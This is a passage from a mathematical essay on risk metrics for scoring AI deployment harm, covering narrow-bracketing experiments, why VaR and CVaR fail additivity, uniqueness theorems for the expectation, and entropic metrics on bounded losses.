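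Rabin and Weizsäcker also tested whether people make such choices in practice. They adapted an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants saw both of these decisions before making either:

- a sure gain of £2.40, or a 25% chance of gaining £10
- a sure loss of £7.50, or a 75% chance of losing £10

Many people take the sure gain and gamble on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is better by 10 pence in every case.

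The laboratory experiment had 190 participants, mostly students, in four groups:

| How participants saw the choices | Stakes | Participants | Chose the inferior combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisions | Small, real | 53 | 28% |
| Two decisions | Small, hypothetical | 44 | 34% |
| Two decisions | 100 times larger, hypothetical | 48 | 54% |
| One choice among the four combinations | Small, real | 45 | 0% |

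The clearest evidence comes from the two groups with small real stakes, which faced the same money and probabilities. Nobody chose the inferior combination in the group for which the experimenters had added up the outcomes. In a survey of the US population with hypothetical stakes, adding up the outcomes in the same problem reduced the share who chose the inferior combination from 66% to 6%. In a statistical model of the survey data, narrow bracketing accounted for about 89% of decisions, although the model assumed that everyone had the same attitude to risk.

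Combining the outcomes helped less in another survey problem, where 29% still chose the inferior combination when they could see all four, down from 50%. Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for this.

They also don't estimate how often decisions outside the laboratory lead to such losses. Neither does the combined-choices theorem, which shows that bad pairs of decisions exist but not how common they are. But a team that makes many varied decisions has many chances to encounter a bad pair, and one is enough to make its overall choice inferior. An evaluation procedure that compares scores decision by decision builds in narrow bracketing, however careful the people who run it are.

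### When one score for the whole deployment is enough

An evaluator who can score the whole deployment at once doesn't need additivity. For the decisions about emails and backups, the team could have calculated the VaR of all four combinations:

| Combination | VaR of the total at 95% | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 16.64 |
| A and B′ | 10 | 4.6 |
| A′ and B | 10 | 13.64 |
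| A′ and B′ | 11 | 1.6 |

It would then have rejected the pair A and B. It would also have rejected the pair A′ and B′, which has by far the lowest expected loss and never loses more than 11, and chosen a pair with about a 4% chance of losing 100 or more. Scoring the total removes the inconsistency between separate decisions, but VaR still does not measure the size of losses beyond its percentile.

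Scoring the whole is feasible when one team controls all the decisions and knows in advance how many runs there will be and how their losses are distributed. A developer choosing between two versions of a model for a fixed month of use could simulate the month's total loss under each version and compare the CVaRs. The work grows quickly with the number of separate choices, since 20 decisions with two options each have 1,048,576 combinations. An additive metric needs only 20 comparisons, because the options with the lowest scores also give the lowest total. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) makes the related point that if people's preferences are additive in this way, an observer can't tell from their choices whether they decide separately or jointly.

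Often nobody can score all the runs together in advance. Different teams may approve different runs, a regulator may have to score a run before knowing who will use the system, or a deployment may have no fixed end. In those cases each run needs a score that doesn't depend on the others.

Scoring each new option together with everything the team has already accepted doesn't solve the problem. In the CVaR example, a team that first accepts a loss of 79 to avoid the single risky run would then compare 182.2 for two risky runs with 183 for one run plus 24, and make the same wasteful choice as before. In the opposite order, it would accept all three risky runs, for a CVaR of only about 109.

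Identical runs can also get very different scores under a running tally. With VaR at 95%, the first 51 catastrophe runs add nothing, because the probability of no catastrophe is still just above 95%. The 52nd run lowers that probability below 95% and raises the score by 100. No further run raises the score until the 356th. A team whose run would be the 52nd would therefore have good reason to delay it until another team has done a run.

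Evaluators can reduce the problem by scoring runs in batches. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study people who divide their income sources into groups, judge the risk within each group jointly and then combine the results. They show that coarser groups make it easier to avoid dominated choices. For the 1,000 catastrophe runs, scoring ten batches of 100 lowers the sum of the 95% CVaRs from 2,000 to about 1,096, which is still about three times the CVaR of the whole series.

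## When is the expectation the only metric with both properties?

The expectation is the only monotone additive metric if the metric must give a finite score to every loss with a finite expectation. The same holds for some much narrower classes of losses, though not for the class of bounded losses. So the answer depends on all the losses the metric must be able to score, not on the particular run an evaluator is scoring.

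### The theorems

Fritz and colleagues prove that the expectation is unique for two kinds of class. In both, losses can be negative (gains), and the statistic must be finite for every loss in the class.

- **Finite p-th moment:** for a fixed p of at least 1, the class contains every loss X with E[|X|^p] < ∞. For p = 1 these are the losses with a finite expectation, and for p = 2 those with a finite variance.
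- **Moment-generating function finite near zero:** the class contains every loss X for which E[exp(aX)] is finite for all a in some interval around 0, however short.

On each of these classes, the monotone additive statistics are exactly the multiples c · E[X] with c ≥ 0. A metric has c = 1, so it must be the expectation. Pomatto and colleagues had already proved this for losses with finite moments of every order.

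On wider classes, not even the expectation qualifies. If the class contains all distributions, or all those with a finite p-th moment for some fixed p below 1, Fritz and colleagues show that the only monotone additive statistic assigns 0 to every loss. That statistic isn't a metric, because it would assign 0 to a guaranteed loss of 1.

The table orders the classes from narrow to wide. Mu and colleagues show that many monotone additive metrics exist for the classes in the first two rows.

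| Losses the metric must score | Example that the row above excludes | Monotone additive metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | – | Many |
| E[exp(aX)] finite for every a | Normal, Poisson | Many |
| E[exp(aX)] finite for a near 0 | Exponential, Laplace | Only the expectation |
| All moments finite | Lognormal | Only the expectation |
| p-th moment finite, for a given p ≥ 1 | Power laws with a finite p-th moment | Only the expectation |
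| p-th moment finite, for a given p < 1 | Power laws with an infinite mean | None |
| All | – | None |

The catastrophe run belongs to every class in the table. Its score can be well above 0.1 under a metric defined only on bounded losses, but must be exactly 0.1 if the metric also covers every exponential loss. Using a tail-sensitive metric for bounded runs and the expectation for everything else would not be additive. The sum of a catastrophe run and an independent exponential loss is unbounded, so its score would be the expectation of the sum, while the two separate scores would add up to more.

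### Wide noise makes the higher mean dominate

The proof relies on a fact about stochastic dominance. If neither of two losses dominates the other, adding the same independent noise to both makes the one with the higher expectation dominate, provided the noise is wide enough and has the right kind of tail. Pomatto and colleagues prove that such noise exists for any two losses with different finite expectations. Tarsney independently found examples of the effect in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory. One example compares a coin flip between winning 2 and losing 1 with doing nothing, when background uncertainty has very heavy tails.

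We can see the effect by comparing a catastrophe run with a certain loss of 0.2. The certain loss has the higher expectation (0.2 against 0.1), but it doesn't dominate, because only the catastrophe run can cause a loss above 0.2. Now add Laplace noise Z to both. This noise is symmetric around 0, and its density is

f(z) = (1/2λ) · exp(−|z|/λ),

where the scale λ sets how wide it is. The table gives the probability that each total exceeds a threshold:

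| Threshold | Certain loss, λ = 50 | Catastrophe run, λ = 50 | Certain loss, λ = 100 | Catastrophe run, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.200% | 50.043% | 50.100% | 50.032% |
| 50 | 18.468% | 18.457% | 30.387% | 30.366% |
| 100 | 6.794% | 6.810% | 18.431% | 18.426% |
| 300 | 0.1244% | 0.1247% | 2.4943% | 2.4936% |

At a scale of 50, the catastrophe run is still more likely to exceed high thresholds. At a scale of 100, the certain loss is more likely to exceed every threshold, including those not in the table, so it dominates. It begins to dominate at a scale of about 79.5.

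The reason lies in the area between the cumulative curves. Write F_X and F_Y for the curves of two losses X and Y. The difference between their expectations is the area between the curves, and noise turns it into a weighted area:

P(X + Z > s) − P(Y + Z > s) = ∫ (F_Y(t) − F_X(t)) · f(s − t) dt.

Let X be the certain loss and Y the catastrophe run. Dominance requires that this weighted area not be negative at any threshold s. The gap between the curves is 0.999 for t between 0 and 0.2, which favours dominance, and −0.001 for t between 0.2 and 100, which counts against it. For thresholds above 100, Laplace noise of scale λ gives a point near t = 100 more weight than a point near 0 by a factor of exp(100/λ), which is 7.4 at a scale of 50 and 2.7 at a scale of 100. With the weight at t = 0 set to 1, the total area is negative at a scale of 50 (0.200 for dominance and 0.319 against) and positive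 at a scale of 100 (0.200 for and 0.172 against).

Normal noise fails here, whatever its standard deviation. Its density falls faster and faster in the tail, so the weight near 100 relative to the weight near 0 grows without limit as the threshold rises. Pomatto and colleagues show that noise that makes the certain loss rank higher must have a tail thick enough to make E[exp(aZ)] infinite for some a. Only a small part of the noise needs such a tail. One of their examples compares doing nothing with a coin flip between winning $12 and losing $10, using noise that has a standard deviation of $3,525 and is about 99% normal.

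Bounded noise also fails, because if Z never exceeds some maximum z, the certain loss plus noise never exceeds z + 0.2, while the catastrophe run plus noise can come close to z + 100. *Characterizing the asymptotic and catalytic stochastic orders on topological abelian groups* (2020) notes that the existence of suitable noise depends strongly on whether the noise must be bounded. The uniqueness proof therefore doesn't carry over to metrics for bounded losses, because it uses unbounded noise, for which those metrics need not be defined.

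### Additivity cancels the noise

Suppose M is a monotone additive metric that gives Laplace noise Z a finite score, and let Y again be the catastrophe run. At a scale of 100, 0.2 + Z dominates Y + Z, so

0.2 + M(Z) = M(0.2 + Z) ≥ M(Y + Z) = M(Y) + M(Z).

Subtracting M(Z) from both sides leaves M(Y) ≤ 0.2. The noise has done its work and disappeared, whatever its score was.

The same argument works for any certain loss above 0.1 if the noise is wide enough (a certain loss of 0.101 needs a scale of about 5,000), so M(Y) can't be above 0.1. Conversely, the catastrophe run plus wide enough noise dominates any certain loss below 0.1 plus the same noise, so M(Y) can't be below 0.1 either and must be exactly 0.1.

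The argument extends beyond the catastrophe run. Fritz and colleagues show that wide Laplace noise works for any two losses with different expectations, provided both belong to the class of losses with moment-generating functions that are finite near zero. Laplace noise also belongs to this class, so the metric has to give it a finite score, which completes the proof for the class.

Laplace noise isn't enough for losses with heavier tails than its own, such as lognormal losses. Pomatto and colleagues instead build the noise by adding a random number of independent terms to a normal variable, and they choose the distribution of those terms to suit the two losses. If both losses have finite moments of every order, so does this noise, and its score cancels by additivity as before. But if the losses only have a finite p-th moment, the construction guarantees the noise a finite moment only of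 order p − 1. The noise may then lie outside the class, so a metric defined on the class would not need to give it a score.

### A surplus hidden in a heavy tail

Fritz and colleagues therefore use a different argument for losses that only have a finite p-th moment. The noise argument still shows that M equals the expectation on bounded losses, but they must also rule out a metric that agrees with the expectation on those losses and adds a penalty for heavy tails.

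Take an unbounded loss X that is never negative. If we cap it at n, the capped loss is bounded, so its score is its expectation. X dominates the capped loss, so M(X) is at least that expectation for every n. As n grows, the expectation of the capped loss approaches E[X], so M(X) is at least E[X], but it could still be larger. Suppose M(X) = E[X] + 0.01. The proof shows in three steps that this surplus would lead to an infinite score.

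1. **Multiply the surplus.** The total of 100n independent copies of X scores n more than its expectation.
2. **Squeeze it into a rare tail.** Choose a threshold so high that the total exceeds it with probability at most 1/n, and that outcomes above it contribute at most 2^(−n) to the p-th moment. Then replace all outcomes below the threshold by their average. This leaves the score unchanged, because the noise argument also works when the bounded part is only one component of a distribution. Finally, subtract that average from every outcome. The result is a loss R_n that is 0 with probability at least 1 − 1/n and otherwise very large. The average is no larger than the expectation of the total, so R_n still scores at least n.
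3. **Splice the tails together.** For each threshold t, take the largest of the probabilities P(R_1 > t), P(R_2 > t) and so on. These maxima define a single loss R that dominates every R_n. Its p-th moment is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it belongs to the class. But by monotonicity its score must be at least n for every n, and no finite number is that large.

So there is no surplus. Fritz and colleagues reach the same conclusion for losses unbounded in both directions by capping one side at a time.

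A safety metric doesn't need to score the loss R, which is a mathematical construction that no evaluator is likely to meet. But leaving R out restricts the metric to a narrower class of losses, and the evaluator then has to say which losses it excludes. Requiring a finite expectation doesn't narrow the class enough, and neither does requiring finite moments of every order.

### Losses with an infinite expectation

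Tasche's example of a loss with an infinite expectation shows that wider classes have no monotone additive metric at all. The loss exceeds any level x above −1 with probability 1/(2 + x). Its expectation when capped at n is ln(n + 2) − 1, which rises from 5.9 for a cap of a thousand to 26.6 for a cap of a trillion and has no upper limit. A monotone additive metric must score each capped loss at its expectation. The uncapped loss is at least as large as every capped version, so its score would have to exceed every number.

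A metric can avoid this result only by giving every certain loss the value 0, which means abandoning the usual unit. On the class of all distributions, the splicing argument then shows that the scores are bounded. By additivity, every score must then be 0, since the sum of n independent copies of a loss that scores s must score ns. Some classes between these extremes allow a nonzero monotone additive statistic that measures only how thick the tail is, but it also gives certain losses the value 0.

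### Why a finite score matters

The entropic metric K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[exp(aX)] is monotone and additive, and for positive a it weights large losses more heavily, so it seems to contradict the theorem. At a = 0.05, the catastrophe run scores 2.75 and the certain loss of 0.2 scores 0.2. Yet adding Laplace noise with a scale of 100 to both makes the certain loss dominate.

This noise has an infinite score under K_a because E[exp(aZ)] is infinite for Laplace noise whenever a is at least 1/λ, which is 0.01 here. Both totals therefore have infinite scores, so M(Z) can't be subtracted from both sides. With a scale of 10, the noise has a finite score of 5.75 but is too narrow to make the certain loss dominate.

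This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Adding Laplace noise makes a sure loss x dominate the catastrophe run Y exactly when K_a(Y) ≤ x for a = 1/λ. Because K_a(Y) rises with a, any entropic metric that still scores Y above x must have a > 1/λ, and the noise has an infinite score for every such a. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, resolve the same apparent contradiction for investors with constant absolute risk aversion.

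The second and third rows of the table of classes differ for the same reason. If E[exp(aX)] must be finite for every a, all entropic metrics with finite a can be used. If it only has to be finite for a near zero, the class contains Laplace distributions of every scale, and each K_a with positive a is infinite for some of them.

### Harm that is never negative

The theorem also requires losses of both signs, because Laplace noise is negative half the time. Many safety metrics need to score only harm, which is never below 0. For such losses, the entropic metrics with negative a are also monotone and additive. They are finite for every non-negative loss, even one with an infinite expectation, because exp(aX) lies between 0 and 1.

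These metrics discount large losses. At a = −0.05, the mishap run, which causes a loss of 1 with probability 0.1, scores 0.098, while the catastrophe run scores 0.020. Raising the catastrophic loss from 100 to a million would still leave the score at 0.020.

No other finite metric on these classes can treat the catastrophe run as worse than its expectation either. Half of the noise argument survives if we replace Laplace noise by exponential noise, which is never negative and exceeds z with probability exp(−z/λ). Let Y be a non-negative loss whose moment-generating function is finite near zero, and let x be a certain loss above E[Y]. For every threshold t above x,

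P(Y + Z > t) ≤ E[exp(−(t − Y)/λ)] = exp(−t/λ) · E[exp(Y/λ)].

When λ is large enough, E[exp(Y/λ)] is at most exp(x/λ), so the right-hand side is at most exp(−(t − x)/λ), which is the probability that x + Z exceeds t. When t is below x, x + Z exceeds t with certainty. So x + Z dominates Y + Z, and additivity gives M(Y) ≤ x. Since x can be as close to E[Y] as we like, M(Y) ≤ E[Y]. The splicing argument extends this to non-negative losses that only have a finite p-th moment for some p ≥ 1.

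The other half of the argument fails because the noise now has a smallest value. The catastrophe run usually causes no loss, so its total with the noise can be closer to 0 than the total of a certain loss of 0.05 can. This allows metrics that score below the expectation, but none that score above it. A certain loss of 0.1 scores 0.1, and the catastrophe run, which has the same expected loss, can never score worse.

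An evaluator could instead allow infinite scores. On non-negative losses, K_a with a positive a is then monotone, additive and tail-sensitive, but it can't distinguish between losses with an infinite score. A run with even a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing its loss from a distribution whose tail is too heavy for K_a scores infinity, as does a run that always draws from that distribution. Both would exceed any finite risk budget. Fritz and colleagues describe the monotone additive statistics with values from 0 to infinity as a rich collection and leave their full description as an open question. They also ask about losses with several dimensions. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (Whitmeyer, 2026) has since characterised the bounded case.

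### When the noise is real

An organisation may actually face the noise used in the proof, as the total loss from its other activities. The expectation's ranking can then hold without assuming additivity. If adding this background loss makes the certain loss of 0.2 dominate the catastrophe run, every monotone metric of the total loss, including VaR and CVaR, ranks the certain loss as at least as bad.

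In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu and colleagues calculate how much background risk is enough to make accepting a gamble stochastically dominate refusing it. For a coin flip between winning $11 and losing $10, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of $156 is enough. The required standard deviation grows in proportion to the stakes, to $7,785 for a flip between winning $550 and losing $500. For comparison, they put the yearly standard deviation of a $100,000 investment in a stock index fund at about $15,000. Yet in a survey they cite, 71% of a bank's wealthy clients turned down the $550 gamble. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who refuse such bets either violate stochastic dominance or bracket narrowly, judging each bet apart from their other risks.

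The argument is strong for small risks against a large background but much weaker for catastrophic harm from AI. For the choice between a certain loss of 0.2 and the catastrophe run, the background needs a scale of about 79.5, which is nearly as large as the catastrophic loss itself. If the loss were 100 million and the certain alternative 200,000, the background would need a scale of 79.5 million. Its tail must also never fall off faster than exponentially, which rules out a background with an upper limit. An organisation whose worst possible AI incident is far larger than anything else it faces has no such background, so the argument does not settle how it should rank the two options.

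### Asking for less than monotonicity

One response to the theorem is to keep additivity and weaken monotonicity. A natural weaker condition is that the metric must not fall under a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability towards both extremes without changing the expectation. For example, replacing the loss of 1 in the mishap run with a 1% chance of losing 100 and a 99% chance of losing nothing keeps the average at 1. The result is the catastrophe run, since the chance of losing 100 is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The metric must therefore score the catastrophe run at least as high as the mishap run, but it doesn't have to respect stochastic dominance.

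Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, determines all additive metrics that meet this condition on the losses with a finite p-th moment:

- If p is at least 2, they are E[X] + c · Var(X), for any c ≥ 0.
- If p is at least 1 but below 2, only the expectation is left.

Pomatto and colleagues had already found the combination of expectation and variance for losses with finite moments of every order. Fritz and colleagues had asked whether the variance is still the only possibility when only the second moment has to be finite. Whitmeyer answers that it is, and that the variance becomes available at exactly p = 2.

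The proof again adds noise. Pomatto and colleagues show that if two losses have the same expectation but different variances, adding suitable independent noise to both makes the one with the larger variance a mean-preserving spread of the other. By additivity, the noise changes both scores by the same amount, so a bounded loss can't score lower than one with the same expectation and a smaller variance. Two bounded losses with the same expectation and variance must also have the same score. If their scores differed, the gap between the total scores would grow with the number of independent copies. Adding one small mean-zero risk to the lower-scoring total would give it the larger variance, but with enough copies it would still score lower, which contradicts the ordering by variance. Since the variances of independent losses add up, the score can depend on the variance only through a constant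 factor c.

For unbounded losses with finite variance, Whitmeyer shows that any surplus over this formula could be concentrated in losses with an arbitrarily small p-th moment. Infinitely many such independent losses can add up to a loss in the class, but their surpluses would add up to infinity.

For p below 2, the class contains losses with infinite variance. Whitmeyer uses a symmetric one that takes the values 2^n and −2^n with probabilities proportional to 2^(−rn), where r lies between p and 2. Replacing its values beyond some cutoff with 0 gives a bounded loss, and the original is a mean-preserving spread of that bounded loss. The bounded loss's variance grows without limit as the cutoff rises. Any positive c would therefore give the original loss an infinite score, so c must be 0.

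The condition could be weakened further. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (Guan, Zou and Hu, 2026) extends the noise result to weaker forms of dominance, for losses that have the same first few moments but differ in the next one.

Under Whitmeyer's theorem, an evaluator chooses only the weight c. At c = 0.01, the mishap run scores about 0.101 and the catastrophe run about 0.2. But no positive c makes this metric monotone, as the coin flips between 0 and L showed. If the harm from a run may have infinite variance, as with a power law where losses exceed x with probability x^(−1.5) for x above 1, giving up monotonicity in this way gains nothing.

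## Which tail-sensitive metrics have both properties when losses are bounded?

If every loss has a cap, a tail-sensitive metric can be both monotone and additive. The metrics with both properties are exactly the weighted averages of the entropic metrics K_a, with a ranging from −∞ to ∞. However, someone has to decide how large a loss must be to count as large, and the score can depend more on the assumed cap than on anything else.

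### How the entropic metrics work

For a loss X and any number a other than 0, the entropic metric is

K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[exp(aX)].

The exponential gives each possible loss a weight. At a = 0.05, the weight doubles with every additional 14 units of loss. The logarithm and the division by a convert the average weight back into units of loss, so a certain loss of c scores c. For the catastrophe run, which loses 100 with probability 0.001,

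E[exp(0.05X)] = 0.999 + 0.001 × e⁵ ≈ 1.1474, and K_0.05(X) = log(1.1474) / 0.05 ≈ 2.75.

K_a never decreases as a increases. It approaches the smallest possible loss as a goes to −∞, the expectation as a goes to 0, and the largest possible loss as a goes to ∞. These limits define K_a at a = −∞, 0 and ∞.

Additivity takes one line to prove. If X and Y are independent, the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations, so

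E[exp(a(X + Y))] = E[exp(aX)] · E[exp(aY)].

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by a gives K_a(X + Y) = K_a(X) + K_a(Y).

For monotonicity, take losses that are never negative. Then

E[exp(aX)] = 1 + a ∫ exp(at) · P(X > t) dt,

where the integral runs over all t from 0 upwards. If X dominates Y, P(X > t) is at least P(Y > t) everywhere, so the integral for X is at least as large. With a positive a, this makes the expectation, its logarithm and K_a at least as large too. With a negative a, the expectation and its logarithm are at most as large, and dividing by a negative number reverses the order again. Bounded losses that can be negative only need a constant added to both first, which shifts both scores equally.

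The mishap run, which loses 1 with probability 0.1, has the same expectation as the catastrophe run, but K_a separates them more and more as a rises:

| a | Mishap run | Catastrophe run | 1,000 catastrophe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.172 | 172 |
| 0.05 | 0.102 | 2.75 | 2,750 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 31.4 | 31,366 |
| ∞ | 1 | 100 | 100,000 |

The score rises steeply between 0.05 and 0.1 because the term for the catastrophe, 0.001 × exp(100a), exceeds the term for no loss once a passes about 0.069. Above that value, the score is roughly 100 − 6.9/a, which is the full loss minus a deduction for the catastrophe's rarity (6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000).

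When risks are small compared with 1/a, K_a is close to the expectation plus a/2 times the variance. The terms that this approximation drops make K_a monotone. The coin flip between losses of 0 and 10 scored 12.5 with a variance weight of 0.3. Under the corresponding entropic metric, with a = 0.6, it scores 8.85, which is less than a guaranteed loss of 10.

K_a also distinguishes a bad tail from a good one, which the variance can't do. For the two earlier runs with an expectation of 11 and a variance of 9, K_0.1 is 11.59 for the one that sometimes loses 20 and 11.35 for the one that sometimes loses only 2. The run with the bad tail has the higher K_a for every a except 0, including negative a, where both values are below 11.

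### Every other metric is an average of these

The main theorem of *Monotone Additive Statistics*, by Mu and colleagues, covers all metrics on bounded losses. A metric M is monotone and additive if and only if

M(X) = ∫ K_a(X) dμ(a),

where μ spreads a total weight of 1 over the values of a from −∞ to ∞, both ends included. Each metric has only one such μ. For example, a metric with 99% of its weight on the expectation and 1% on the largest possible loss gives the catastrophe run 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.099.

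The formula is older than the theorem. Goovaerts, Kaas and colleagues (2004), in *A Comonotonic Image of Independence for Additive Risk Measures*, derived it for insurance premiums. An earlier characterisation, by Gerber and Goovaerts in 1981, had led to averages of a different quantity, the Esscher premium

E[X exp(aX)] / E[exp(aX)].

The Esscher premium is the expected loss after reweighting every outcome by exp(aX). It is additive but not monotone. At a = 0.1, the catastrophe run has a premium of 95.7. Suppose the run now loses 50 whenever it would have lost nothing. This makes the run far worse, but its premium falls to 56.5 because the large loss no longer gets nearly all the weight. By contrast, K_0.1 rises from 31.4 to 51.4.

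K_a is the unweighted average of the Esscher premiums for all parameters between 0 and a. Goovaerts and colleagues use this to show that an average of Esscher premiums is also an average of entropic metrics exactly when the weight, apart from any at 0 or at the two ends, does not increase as the parameter moves away from 0.

However, their theorem assumes more than monotonicity. It requires a form of continuity, and X must not score worse than Y whenever K_a(X) ≤ K_a(Y) for every a. Mu and colleagues assume only that the metric is monotone and additive, and derive the rest by adding common noise, as in the proof that the expectation is unique on wider classes.

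For example, let X be a loss of 11 with probability 49% and 1 otherwise, and let Y be a loss of 10 with probability 50% and 0 otherwise. K_a(X) is greater than K_a(Y) for every a, but X doesn't dominate Y, because X exceeds any threshold between 1 and 10 with probability 49%, while Y does so with probability 50%.

Suppose we add the same independent noise, spread evenly between 0 and 10, to both X and Y. The gap between the two totals' chances of exceeding s is then the average of the original gap over the ten units below s. The original gap is 50 percentage points in favour of X between 0 and 1, one point in favour of Y between 1 and 10, and 49 points in favour of X between 10 and 11. Any stretch of ten units that reaches into the middle part also covers one unit of the outer parts in total, so the average always favours X, and X dominates once the noise is added.

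Suitable bounded noise exists whenever K_a(X) is above K_a(Y) for every a, including −∞ and ∞. A normal variable with a very large variance V works if we cut it off far enough out. Its density at s − t is the product of a factor that depends only on s, the factor exp((s/V)t), and a factor that is nearly constant over the range of the two losses. The gap at threshold s therefore has the same sign as

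(E[exp(aX)] − E[exp(aY)]) / a, with a = s/V,

which is positive exactly when K_a(X) is above K_a(Y). Each threshold thus compares the two losses at one value of a. The conditions on the smallest and largest possible losses take care of thresholds far out, where the approximation breaks down.

The noise is bounded, so its score is finite, and additivity then lets us subtract that score from both sides to get M(X) ≥ M(Y). If K_a(X) = K_a(Y) for some a, we first add a small constant loss to X and then let that constant shrink to 0. So M(X) depends only on the values of K_a(X) across all a, and it never decreases when those values rise.

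The last step is to show that M averages the heights of this curve. Adding independent losses adds their curves, and a certain loss of c has a flat curve at height c. Suppose the curve of X is never more than m/n above the curve of Y, where m and n are whole numbers. Then the sum of n independent copies of X has a score at most m above that of n copies of Y, so M(X) is at most M(Y) + m/n. Losses with nearly the same curve therefore have nearly the same score. This lets Mu and colleagues extend M to all continuous curves as a linear rule that never gives a non-negative curve a negative value. By the Riesz representation theorem, every such rule is a weighted average of the curve's heights.

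### Which weights to choose

The first decision is whether to allow negative values of a. Mu and colleagues show that a metric with any weight on positive a scores some rare, large losses above their expectation, and that one with any weight on negative a scores some losses below theirs. K_−0.05 gives 97.2 to a run that loses 100 with probability 0.999, although the expected loss is 99.9. Goovaerts and colleagues call it unsound business practice to include negative values in an insurance premium, and it is also unsound to include them in a safety metric that should never discount severe harm.

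Putting all the weight on a ≥ 0 solves this. The score is then never below the expectation, and a mean-preserving spread never lowers it. Whitmeyer uses this second condition in place of monotonicity. *Optimal Investment with Risk Controlled by Weighted Entropic Risk Measures* (2021) calls this subfamily "weighted entropic risk measures".

An evaluator can use a single a or spread the weight over several. A single value has one clear advantage when systems share traffic. Suppose the metric puts 99% of its weight on the expectation and 1% on the largest possible loss. System A always loses 1 and scores 1. System B has the loss distribution of the catastrophe run and scores 1.099, so A looks safer. The developer then sends half of all runs, at random, to a third system with the same loss distribution as B.

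Combining A with the third system gives an expected loss of 0.55 and a largest possible loss of 100, for a score of 1.54. Combining B with the third system gives 1.099 again. B now looks safer than A, although neither system has changed. The third system already has a possible loss of 100, so B's largest possible loss no longer counts against it.

K_0.05 is 1 for A and 2.75 for B on their own, and 1.89 and 2.75 when each is mixed with the third system. Mixing can't reverse the order because it averages each system's expected value of exp(aX) with the third system's, using the same weights. Mu and colleagues prove that the single K_a are the only monotone additive metrics for which mixing never reverses an order. Economists call this requirement the independence axiom, but it is unrelated to whether losses are independent.

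### A million runs get no discount

A common objection to additive tail metrics is that they ignore the benefits of pooling. Under K_0.05, each catastrophe run scores 2.75 whether it is the only one or one of a million. But the total loss over a million independent runs is quite predictable, with an expectation of 100,000 and a probability of less than one in 100 million of exceeding 120,000. An evaluator who relied on the total score of 2.75 million would accept a certain loss of 2.7 million to avoid the runs.

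Part of the objection is mistaken, because an additive metric can still give credit for spreading risk. If 1,000 runs always failed together, their total would be a loss of 100,000 with probability 0.001, and K_0.05 would be about 99,862. For 1,000 independent runs it is 2,750. Goovaerts and colleagues prove more generally that, with weights only on a ≥ 0, the score of losses that rise and fall together is at least the sum of their separate scores. This is compatible with additivity because K_a, unlike CVaR, doesn't grow in proportion to the size of a loss.

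People who raise this objection also tend to confuse the average loss with the total. With more runs, the average loss per run settles near 0.1, but the total becomes less certain. The total's standard deviation is 3.16 for one run, about 100 for 1,000 runs and about 3,160 for a million. Each new run adds the same independent risk to the existing total. If a run's score fell as others were added, the evaluator would need to know about all the others to score it, and separate decisions could again lead to a dominating total loss. Insurers face the same problem when they split a portfolio's premium among its policies, and Goovaerts and colleagues consider additivity particularly desirable there if the policies are independent.

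This explains why the score per run should be constant, but not why the constant should be 2.75 when the expected loss is 0.1, so I think the objection is still partly valid.

A smaller a brings the score closer to the expectation. At a = 0.001, the million runs score about 105,000. But a single catastrophe run scores 0.105 against 0.100 for the mishap run, so the metric is barely tail-sensitive. No fixed value of a gives heavy weight to a single risk of losing 100 and also keeps the score of a million such risks near their expected total. Lowering a as the number of runs grows would do both, but the metric would no longer be additive.

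Under K_0.05, a certain loss of 2,750 is as bad as the uncertain total loss over 1,000 runs. The figure is not a forecast of that total, but it can be used to calculate an upper limit on the probability of a very large total.

### Metrics that are only subadditive

Evaluators who can't agree on one set of weights could calculate several monotone additive metrics and use the highest score. The result is monotone, and it is subadditive for independent losses, because the highest score of a total can't exceed the sum of the highest scores of its parts.

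Suppose one evaluator wants K_0.05 and another wants the metric with 1% of its weight on the largest possible loss:

| Loss | K_0.05 | 99% expectation, 1% largest loss | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe run | 2.750 | 1.099 | 2.750 |
| Mishap run | 0.102 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Both runs together | 2.852 | 1.208 | 2.852 |

The two runs together score 2.852, slightly less than the 2.859 that their separate scores add up to.

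Mu and colleagues extend their representation to monotone metrics that are subadditive for independent losses and exactly additive for identical independent copies. When losses are bounded, every such metric is the highest score from some family of weighted averages of K_a.

The condition on identical copies excludes CVaR from this family, since CVaR scores 1,000 catastrophe runs at 347 instead of 2,000. Metrics in the family score 1,000 identical runs at exactly 1,000 times the score of one. They are therefore a cautious way to settle a disagreement about weights, but they don't resolve the objection about pooling.

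### The unit of harm

The product aX must be a pure number, so the unit of a is "one over harm". A value of 0.05 is ambiguous until the evaluator specifies whether it is per dollar, per thousand dollars or per injured person. If a team starts recording losses in a unit ten times as large but leaves a at 0.05, the catastrophe's loss changes from 100 to 10. Measured in the old unit, the run's score falls from 2.75 to 0.13 (0.013 in the new unit).

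Converting a along with the losses avoids the error, but someone still has to choose a. That choice sets the scale, 1/a, at which losses begin to count as large. For a = 0.05, the scale is 20.

An evaluator might prefer a metric that needs no such scale, so that multiplying every loss by a positive number t multiplies the score by t. VaR and CVaR have this property. Among monotone additive metrics on bounded losses, very few do, and we can work out which. The definition of K_a gives

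K_a(tX) = t · K_ta(X).

Multiplying the losses by t therefore has the same effect as multiplying every a by t and then multiplying the result by t. Since each metric has only one set of weights, it is independent of the unit only if multiplying every a by t leaves those weights unchanged.

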